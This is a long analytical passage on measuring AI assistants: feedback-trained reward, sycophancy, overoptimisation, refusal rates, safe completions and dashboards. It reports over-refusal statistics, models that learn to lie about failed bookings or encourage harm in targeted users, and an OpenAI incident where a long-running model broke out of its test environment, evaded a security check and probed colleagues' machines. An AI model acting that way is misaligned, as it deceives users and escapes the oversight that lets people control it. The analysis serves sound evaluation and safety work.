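Meta tested this kind of training on real users and published more figures than OpenAI did. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love" reaction, that people can give to answers from Meta AI, the company's public chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, and combined its scores with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in the weight given to the heart score.

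| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive one. The version trained most heavily on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. New York Times sources described nearly the opposite problem in ChatGPT's April update, which they said did too much to keep conversations going. A rating's side effects evidently depend on when and why people give it.

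Someone looking only at heart reactions would have chosen the version with the highest weight. Another model, not users, scored helpfulness, so the 16% drop does not directly measure harm. Han and colleagues still considered the lower weight a better balance. They found that trying several weights and reading the answers was a practical way to limit the problem, but not to eliminate it.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, their reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts. A company can therefore predict a rating accurately, but this result doesn't show that the rating measures what the company wants.

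### Harm aimed at the few who reward it

Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because an experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the Llama model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

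In one scenario, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In another scenario, which resembled therapy, most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to do harmful things, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged the harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice, because a model earns the most reward by giving each group the answers that group likes.

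When 2% of users rewarded harm, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two with these users, and might well find none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the change in the trained model, which scored no differently from the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, however, the assistant stopped lying and steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

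The researchers designed situations in which harmful answers would earn good ratings, and they describe one of their four scenarios as unrealistic. The study therefore doesn't show how often real users would teach a model to behave this way, though it does show that a small number of such users can be enough. The results also held for larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small compared with the models behind leading assistants.

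### How far a developer can push an imperfect reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of optimising harder for an imperfect reward. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised answers to score well on a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

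The simplest form of optimisation is to have a model write *n* answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score then follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*).

*R* is the improvement in the gold score, and *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. Formally, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here that divergence equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how much the proxy's flaws matter as selection gets stronger.

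With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of six answers improves the gold score by about 0.75. Keeping the best of 150 gives the maximum improvement of 1. With the best of 22,000, the improvement falls back to 0.75, although the proxy score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, the formula is *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

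Gao and colleagues derived the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Simple random error in a proxy, the regressional kind of Goodhart failure, would normally only slow the improvement, so if harder selection makes the answers worse, something else must be wrong with the proxy.

Later researchers found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of rating data to the picture. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly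 in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons between answers and *K* is the divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, pushing harder brings no further gain and risks making the answers worse. More data raises the limit, but slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M* and raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

All three papers use a language model in place of human judgement. Their results show how a proxy diverges from a known standard, but not the point at which optimising it further would start to harm real employees' interests.

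### What carries over to an assistant tuned on staff ratings

An employer that trains a model on its staff's thumbs up has the same problem, with far less data. Suppose 5,000 employees each send 100 messages a month. If they react as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts, the employer gets 500 ratings a month. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A company of this size could easily train on noise, although a rating of a single answer isn't the same as a comparison, and employees may rate more often if asked.

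Many employers will never train a model, but they can still select for flattery when they choose between versions or rewrite the assistant's standing instructions. Changes made by the supplier also affect them. OpenAI considered its April update fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a business customer using a product like this would have had to notice the change itself. Such changes would be easier to notice if someone tested the assistant after each update with the same set of questions that invite flattery, such as a request to assess a bad business plan.

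The evidence on sycophancy applies best to questions of judgement. Employees ask whether a proposal is ready or whether they were right to complain about a colleague, and they may prefer to hear yes. They have less reason to reward an assistant for approving a spreadsheet formula that visibly gives the wrong total. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, so the size of the effect for business plans and drafts is uncertain. The mental health cases are even less like office use, because they involved people who confided in ChatGPT, some for many hours a day.

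The failed bookings have a closer parallel in the workplace, where an assistant may tell an employee that it has filed an expense claim or updated a customer's record, and the employee may give it a thumbs up before finding out that it hasn't. An employer can check such claims more easily than the simulated users could, because it owns the systems that hold the records and can compare them with what the assistant said.

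Small groups are a problem at work too. If one sales team likes optimistic forecasts and rates them highly, a model trained on everyone's ratings could learn to give that team inflated forecasts while the company's overall satisfaction score barely moves. Breaking the score down by team would not reveal this, because the team is satisfied, so someone would have to check the forecasts against actual sales.

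Staff ratings are least suitable as a target when the assistant should refuse a request. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for valid refusals, because users seldom react well to refusals, even appropriate ones. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect. An employee who asks for a colleague's salary and is refused may well give a thumbs down, and a product team that has to raise its satisfaction score can do so by letting the assistant answer.

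## Refusal rates and OpenAI's move from refusing to safe answers

A falling refusal rate usually looks like good news, even when a product team has pleased users by letting the assistant answer requests it should decline. Most refusals in an office are mistakes, and employees resent them, so a team that gets rid of them has normally done something useful. But the rate can fall just as far because the assistant has become more willing to help someone copy the customer database.

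### Two rates in one number

The overall rate combines the share of harmful requests that the assistant refuses, which should be high, with over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which should be low. If *p* is the proportion of requests that are harmful, then

overall refusal rate = *p* × refusal rate for harmful requests + (1 − *p*) × refusal rate for harmless requests.

At a hypothetical company, staff send an AI assistant 100,000 requests a month, 500 of them harmful. At first the assistant refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 4% of the rest. Management wants the refusal rate halved, and the product team can do this in two ways.

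| | At first | Looser guardrail | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 450 (90%) | 300 (60%) | 450 (90%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 3,980 (4%) | 1,990 (2%) | 1,791 (1.8%) |
| Overall refusal rate | 4.43% | 2.29% | 2.24% |
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 200 | 50 |

With a looser guardrail, the assistant refuses fewer requests of every kind. With better discrimination, it can more reliably tell a payroll clerk's routine question from an attempt to look up a colleague's salary. Harmful compliance, meaning helping with a request the assistant should have declined, quadruples in the first case and stays the same in the second. The dashboard shows a refusal rate of 2.29% or 2.24%, and nobody could tell from those figures which change had happened.

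The overall refusal rate is a very poor measure of harmful compliance because harmful requests are rare. If this assistant stopped refusing them altogether, the rate would fall by only 0.45 percentage points. The rate is a tolerable measure of over-refusal because about 90% of the original refusals are mistakes.

Reading a random sample of conversations has the same weakness. In a sample of 100 refusals, a reviewer would find about 90 harmless requests, enough to see the problem in an afternoon. In a sample of 1,000 answered requests, the reviewer would find an average of 0.5 harmful ones before the team loosened the guardrail and 2 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. User complaints won't reveal the harmful answers either, because users who are refused a reasonable request may complain, but those who get help with a harmful one have no reason to. Most of the pressure on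 a product team is therefore about over-refusal.

### Other ways the number can fall

The refusal rate can also fall because the mix of requests changes, even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the company adds a button that summarises meetings, and staff press it 100,000 times a month with no refusals. The refusal rate drops from 4.43% to 2.22%, about as much as in the two cases above.

Users also adapt to refusals. Some stop asking the kinds of question that the assistant keeps refusing, or take them to a tool the company hasn't approved. Others reword their questions. If the assistant refuses a question and then answers a reworded version, the log contains one refusal and one answer. If the question was harmless, the employee still got an answer, but if it was harmful, the guardrail failed despite the logged refusal. As staff learn which wording works, they use it the first time,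 and the log no longer contains a refusal.

The definition of refusal in the OECD catalogue covers only explicit refusals, so a vague answer without any "I can't help with that" counts as help. If the invented assistant gave empty answers to 1,000 of the harmless questions it used to refuse, its refusal rate would fall to 3.43%, but the people who asked would be no better off.

A supplier can also send a blocked request to another model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, whose automatic filters pass some requests to an older, less capable Opus model. A commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, estimates that this happens to something like 5% of a person's natural queries. It defends the arrangement because the realistic alternative would be to use Opus for everything. An employee whose request is rerouted still gets an answer, perhaps a worse one, so a simple count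 of refusals doesn't include these cases.

### A high rate is not evidence of safety

Security staff may make the opposite mistake and take a high refusal rate as a sign that the guardrails work. The OECD catalogue entry somewhat encourages this by presenting the rate as a measure of a model's safety, although it also warns about over-refusal. Suppose the invented company tightens its filter after a scare, and the assistant now refuses 8% of harmless requests but still only 90% of harmful ones. The overall refusal rate nearly doubles to 8.41%, but the same 50 harmful requests get through and staff face 3,980 more refusals of harmless requests.

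With real models, a stricter guardrail often has both benefits and drawbacks. In coding tests on cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, according to its June 2026 system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. A bank with few programmers might welcome that trade-off, while a team of security engineers would run into the extra refusals every day.

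### Assistants that should stick to one job

Many internal assistants have a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about holiday entitlement, and are supposed to decline harmless but unrelated requests, such as the MedTech assistant's question about air fryers and omega-3. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models keep to such limits. It gave 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 21 roles each, such as booking medical appointments. Written instructions for each role listed what the assistant should and should not handle.

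For each role, the researchers measured how often the assistant accepted requests within its remit and how often it refused exam questions on unrelated subjects. They asked the exam questions directly and again after another model had rewritten them to resemble the assistant's normal work. In the paper's example, the appointment assistant declines to convert a mixed number into an improper fraction, but does the conversion when the user describes the number as "Ms. Johnson's mixed-number transaction" in a compliance audit.

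Lei and colleagues combine the results in one score, the harmonic mean

2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*),

where *A* is the acceptance rate for proper requests and *R* is the average of the two refusal rates for off-topic ones. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an assistant that refuses everything scores zero. These are some of the results in English, in per cent:

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Direct off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Combined score |
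|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99 | 80 | 36 | 73 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |

Mistral and Qwen-3 have almost the same combined score but opposite faults. Mistral refused more than a quarter of proper requests, while Qwen-3 answered about seven in ten of the disguised off-topic questions. For a holiday-entitlement assistant, Qwen-3's fault is much less harmful, since an employee who gets some help with fractions does little damage. So even a score designed to balance the two errors can hide the one that matters to a particular employer. In Hindi, Mistral refused 99.7% of the direct off-topic questions and 96.8% of the disguised ones, so it would look very safe on refusal rate alone, but it accepted only 49% of proper requests.

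Lei and colleagues think that answering a harmless off-topic question is more serious than it looks, because an assistant that ignores one instruction may ignore others. That is plausible, but the benchmark's off-topic questions are all harmless, so it can't test whether a model that wrongly answers a question about fractions would also wrongly answer one about salaries. Part of the problem also seems easy to reduce. Adding a reminder of the assistant's instructions to the prompt improved Llama-3.3's result by 41%.

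### How OpenAI trains a model to give safe answers

In August 2025 OpenAI described a training method that aims for something between a full answer and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI had previously trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. This made the models sensitive to wording. The paper gives two versions of a question about setting off a fireworks composition from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 gave detailed figures when the question was phrased as a technical calculation but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information.

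The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. Training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a model a request together with its written rules for that kind of content, and tells it to consult the rules before answering. A second model, acting as judge, discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it learns to apply them without seeing them. The examples teach it to choose between three responses:

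- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- general guidance without operational detail, if the content is restricted but not forbidden
- a polite refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to safety-related requests, and two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering something useful instead. The reward is the product of the two scores:

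*r* = *h* × *s*.

With invented scores, four answers to a risky question might come out as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. If OpenAI instead added the scores with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the full instructions would earn 0.8 and beat the general explanation at 0.76.

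The protection is weaker for minor violations, which get intermediate safety scores. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.8 scores 0.8, more than the fully compliant explanation, so the model can still score higher by committing a minor violation.

OpenAI also changed its policy on crime. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse anything too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether an answer would meaningfully lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a procedure for stealing a car. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give other users.

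### What the safe-answer tests found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. The first pair differed only in the method of safety training, so that comparison better isolates the method's effect. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. An automated grader sorted the requests by apparent intent, judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's rules, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

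| Intent of the request | Safety, matched pair | Helpfulness, matched pair | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Unclear | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

The method was meant to improve responses to requests with unclear intent, and it did so in both pairs. The large increase in helpfulness to malicious users follows largely from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 by definition, safety advice scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3. A model trained to offer alternatives will score well without giving malicious users what they asked for. The grader also tended to label ambiguous requests malicious, so some of these users probably had legitimate reasons.

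GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were less dangerous than o3's. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of the GPT-5 answers that the grader marked as unsafe could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A refusal rate can't measure this improvement, because it counts an answer with one slightly careless sentence the same as an answer with a complete recipe.

The human check is stronger evidence than the results from OpenAI's grader, which applied OpenAI's own rules. Reviewers who had not seen the rules compared answers to 2,000 requests on criminal and other illicit topics. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the new method's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the old one. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one's in 30%, with the rest tied. This is good evidence that the new method made answers more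 helpful without making them more harmful, although the reviewers still considered about one answer in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe.

The method did slightly worse than refusal training in one category of the matched test, malicious requests about crime. Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures were probably of low severity, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations. OpenAI graded the answers one at a time, so the results don't show whether a patient user could assemble a forbidden procedure from several permitted overviews. All the tests come from OpenAI, which developed the method and sells the model.

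Safe answers make refusals harder to count. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question begins with an apology and says that it can't give detailed instructions. It then names the relevant safety standards and offers to draft a checklist of specifications to request from the supplier. A program that searches for apologies would record a refusal, even if a professional got most of what they needed. Other partial answers contain no apology and would count as full help. An employer that switches between a model trained to refuse and one trained to give safe answers could therefore see its refusal rate change considerably with no change in the amount of harm. It would learn more by sorting responses into full answers, partial answers and refusals, and checking in each group whether the assistant made the right choice.

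### How people judge a refusal

Partial answers are also easier on users, according to *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot answers. The researchers supplied a neutrally worded question and a motive for asking it. For example, a participant requesting classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or might want to turn the jokes against a particular group. Each answer was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a partial answer or a full one.

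People rated every kind of refusal below a full answer. Flat refusals did worst, and partial answers lowered ratings such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much. Matching the participant's expectations mattered most, while the assigned motive had almost no effect on its own. People preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions, and in that role they reacted more negatively to an appropriate refusal than people assigned harmless motives did to a mistaken one.

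A satisfaction score is therefore a bad counter-metric for the refusal rate. If a team loosens a guardrail, refusals fall and satisfaction rises, so the dashboard shows two improvements that seem to confirm each other.

Zheng and colleagues had screened all the answers to make sure that none contained anything harmful, which makes the preference for full answers less disturbing. Participants were approving of a list of jokes rather than working malware. They were also playing a part, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took it. Someone who really wants a colleague's medical records may be even more annoyed by a refusal, but the study can't establish that.

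The study's partial answers were deliberately vague and, unlike OpenAI's, never mentioned that anything was missing. Zheng and colleagues write of an "illusion of compliance". Participants rated the answers immediately, before they could have discovered the gap. An employee who asks how to dispose of a chemical and gets a smooth but incomplete answer may act on it. GPT-5's reply about fireworks is less smooth, but the user knows what it has left out. An employer that picks the highest-rated style of refusal could end up with the less honest one.

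Zheng and colleagues also found that nine models available in early 2025 seldom gave partial answers. The six automated graders they tested, five of them reward models, often ranked partial answers last. OpenAI has since moved toward rewarding such answers.

### Rates for recent models

The remedy for a mixed refusal rate is to measure its two parts separately, on sets of requests that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. Benchmarks for both errors existed by 2024, and developers now report the two rates side by side for some of their tests. Anthropic (2026) gives recent figures on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards:

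| Test | Model | Harmful requests refused or answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity requests to a coding agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| The same | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 1.1% |
| Single questions about elections | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 0.33% |
| Single questions related to eating disorders | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.6% | 0% |

The first two rows compare real models. Haiku 5.5 refuses more of the harmful requests and fewer of the permitted ones than its predecessor, so it is better at telling them apart. The overall refusal rate, however, depends heavily on the mix of requests. It rose from 39% to 43% in this test, where half of the requests were harmful. If only 0.5% had been harmful, as in the invented company, it would have fallen from 11.6% to 1.5%. (Both calculations assume that the model refused every permitted request it did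 not help with.) A company's real over-refusal rate would be lower than the test's, because the permitted requests in the test were all sensitive ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses.

The coding results also show that current models still help with a fair number of harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% and Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it adds to its products, so customers should see fewer failures. The test ran each of 61 harmful requests ten times, which shows how consistent the model is but doesn't cover more kinds of misuse. The election test had 300 harmful requests, and even with no failures, the true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as about 1%.

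A model can refuse fewer harmless requests while complying with more harmful ones. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But only 97.84% of its responses to harmful requests were safe, down from 99.27%, so its failure rate roughly tripled. Nearly all of the decline came from questions about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. On an ordinary dashboard, this model would have looked like an improvement. Nothing in the summary suggests that Anthropic weakened a guardrail to get these results, but a looser guardrail would produce the same pattern.

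Scores near 100% also make it hard to tell models apart, so in a February 2026 system card Anthropic reported experimental, harder versions of both tests alongside the standard ones. Both rates miss some bad answers, such as a clumsy reply to someone in distress, which is neither a refusal nor an answer to a request the model should have declined. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal but some worse responses to people talking about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems by changing the standing instructions of its own chatbot, but a business using the model through other software would not automatically get that change.

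An employer can't simply adopt the supplier's figures, because public tests cover malware, elections and drugs, while harmful requests inside a company are more likely to involve a colleague's pay, an unannounced merger or a way round the expenses policy. Only the employer knows which of these requests its assistant should refuse, and from whom. For example, payroll staff routinely need to ask about salaries, but answering the same question for almost anyone else would breach a colleague's privacy.

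### Reported cases of loosened guardrails

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, is a prominent example of weak guardrails in a popular product. Around the beginning of 2026, users had it digitally undress people, including children, in uploaded photographs. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* cites researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate of about 6,700 undressed or sexually suggestive images an hour. After protests from regulators and users, X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing and restricted image generation to paying subscribers. It said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

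The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon have since sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. O'Shei (2026) reports in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* that they allege the company knowingly failed to block such images while advertising strong protections. A study cited in the Virginia case estimates that Grok produced three million sexualised images in ten days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. O'Shei, writing on a personal blog, says that operators remove such controls to increase engagement. He may be right, but the claims he reports from the lawsuits concern what the company knew and advertised, not which metrics it was trying to raise.

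Former employees have described a different motive. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch* relays interviews in which two people who had left xAI told The Verge, a technology news site, that staff were frustrated by the company's neglect of safety. One said that Musk was actively trying to make the model less restrained because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. Musk said a wave of departures at the time was part of a reorganisation to make xAI more effective. If the former employee is right, the guardrails were weak because Musk objected to them on principle, and better metrics would not have changed much.

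Grok's usage figures still show why a company in this position might hesitate to tighten its guardrails. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, cites a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of this traffic may be legal and involve only adults, so the share doesn't measure abuse. But a count of active users could depend heavily on what the guardrails allow. Some customers also want looser guardrails. Novak (2026), in *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, takes his title from complaints about Grok that users sent to the US Federal Trade Commission.

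Musk also publicised the trend. Masnick and Bode report in *grok*, a collection of articles on the news site Techdirt, that he asked Grok to put his face on a picture of an actor in a bikini and called the result "perfect". As criticism grew, he said that people who misused the tool would "suffer consequences". The reporting establishes that Grok's guardrails were weak, that Musk helped popularise the images they allowed, and that Grok's traffic benefited from permissive rules, but not that xAI loosened a guardrail to raise usage or satisfaction.

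Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 says that the model may now search source code for security flaws at every level of access, which Fable 5 could not, so that defenders can check their own code. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. A change like this reclassifies a whole group of requests from harmful to harmless. The refusal rate falls, and measured harmful compliance may not rise, because the definition of harm has changed along with the guardrail. Judging whether the change is wise requires weighing how much it helps defenders against how much it helps attackers, which neither rate measures.

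Customer dissatisfaction can influence such decisions without making them wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new version partly as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that when Fable 5.2 followed in November, the company said its cybersecurity and biology safeguards were as robust as before and caused fewer unnecessary blocks. To check whether the safeguards had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, a customer would need to know how often each version blocked both kinds, measured on the same requests.

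All of these cases concern products or models that companies offer to outside customers. There is no well-documented case of an employer loosening the guardrails of an internal assistant to improve its refusal rate or satisfaction score. That absence is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because employers rarely publish their filter settings, and an outsider can't test an internal assistant the way journalists and researchers tested Grok.

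## Harmful use that a healthy dashboard does not show

An employer can read its assistant's logs, which outside researchers cannot, but harm can stay hidden there too. All the numbers on a typical dashboard can improve while harm increases. The dashboard counts the incidents somebody noticed, averages over conversations that are nearly all harmless, collects ratings from the people the assistant helped, and records whether the assistant finished its tasks.

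### Incident counts depend on detection

Suppose staff at a company misuse the assistant 40 times in one quarter, and the security team detects half of the cases and reports 20 incidents. In the next quarter, misuse rises to 60 cases but detection falls to 25%, perhaps because staff have learned which wording sets off the filter. The team now reports 15 incidents, so the dashboard shows a 25% fall even though misuse has risen by 50%.

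The number of reported incidents is the number of actual cases multiplied by the detection rate, so it means little without an estimate of that rate. If the team had raised detection to 75% in the second quarter, it would have reported 45 incidents and probably had to justify the figure. A manager who sets a target of fewer reported incidents therefore rewards the team for not looking for harmful use.

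The team could estimate its detection rate by planting cases. If colleagues send 40 realistic test requests and the team's normal process catches 10, the detection rate is about 25%, and 15 reports would mean about 60 real cases. With only 40 tests, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%, which puts the number of cases between about 36 and 118. Employees who deliberately misuse the assistant may also hide it better than colleagues writing test requests, in which case even 118 could be too low.

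### Rare harm that users like

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, and for ones in which people handed their moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, such as those in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion.

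At that rate, a company with 100,000 conversations a month would have 76 of them. Even if users rated every conversation and gave all 76 a thumbs down, a satisfaction rate of 80% would drop only to 79.94%. The refusal rate would hardly change either.

The people in these conversations may not give a thumbs down. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs up than the baseline. This result from real use fits the experiments on sycophancy. But people chose which conversations to rate, and the classification covers the potential for harm, which is much easier to see in a transcript than harm itself. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it. They think the true figure is probably higher, because few people come back to tell a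 chatbot that its advice went wrong.

The rate also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. An office assistant probably gets fewer of the risky conversations, but it could still get some. In one pattern in the data, people took everyday events, including events at work, as proof of a conspiracy against them, and the chatbot agreed.

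Employees who misuse an assistant on purpose have even less reason to give it a thumbs down when it helps them.

### The model OpenAI paused

Employers usually judge an agent by whether it finishes its task, but an agent can finish a task by breaking a rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening inside the company. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that can work unsupervised for very long periods, and it paused that access after the model repeatedly did things it should not have done.

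In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark in which contestants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the benchmark's rule that contestants publish on GitHub. To do this, it spent an hour finding a way around restrictions that should have kept it from reaching anything outside its test environment.

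The model would have scored very well on task success, because it had found a training method significantly better than earlier ones. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record entries cited it. A measure of real-world effect, which is usually better than a count of finished tasks, would therefore also have rated the model highly. Neither measure would have shown that it had ignored an instruction and broken out of its confinement. Earlier models gave up on publishing when they met the same restrictions, and a strict count of completed steps would have scored that safer behaviour as a failure.

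The model had two conflicting instructions, so its choice of GitHub looks more like a mistake than defiance, but that doesn't excuse the hour it spent getting past a restriction.

A second incident is harder to excuse. OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem, and the model tried to obtain successful solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check and said so openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, but someone had to read the log to find this. If the model had obtained a working solution, a success count would have credited it with solving the problem.

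OpenAI concluded that its controls approved or blocked one action at a time when the problem was where a series of actions was heading. The company built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions, which had been a weakness. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Users can now also inspect long sessions more easily.

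Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end, and failed only because the command timed out. In another, it explored machines it had no good reason to access and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. An employer with stricter access rules might rate the second case as more severe.

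The rerun used incidents OpenAI already knew about, so it could not test the monitor on kinds of misconduct that nobody had noticed the first time, a limitation the account does not discuss. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI can count only the circumvention it detects, and the account gives no figures for incidents, sessions or false alarms. The decision to pause is easier to praise, because OpenAI acted on problems that the model's impressive results did not show.

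### How often success hides a violation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured the problem on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The test normally gives credit if the database ends up in the right state. They withheld that credit if the agent broke or misstated a company rule, claimed to have done something it hadn't, reported false data, ignored what the customer wanted or left a question unanswered. They ran each task four times.

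| Model | Shop, usual success rate | Shop, without violations | Airline, usual success rate | Airline, without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

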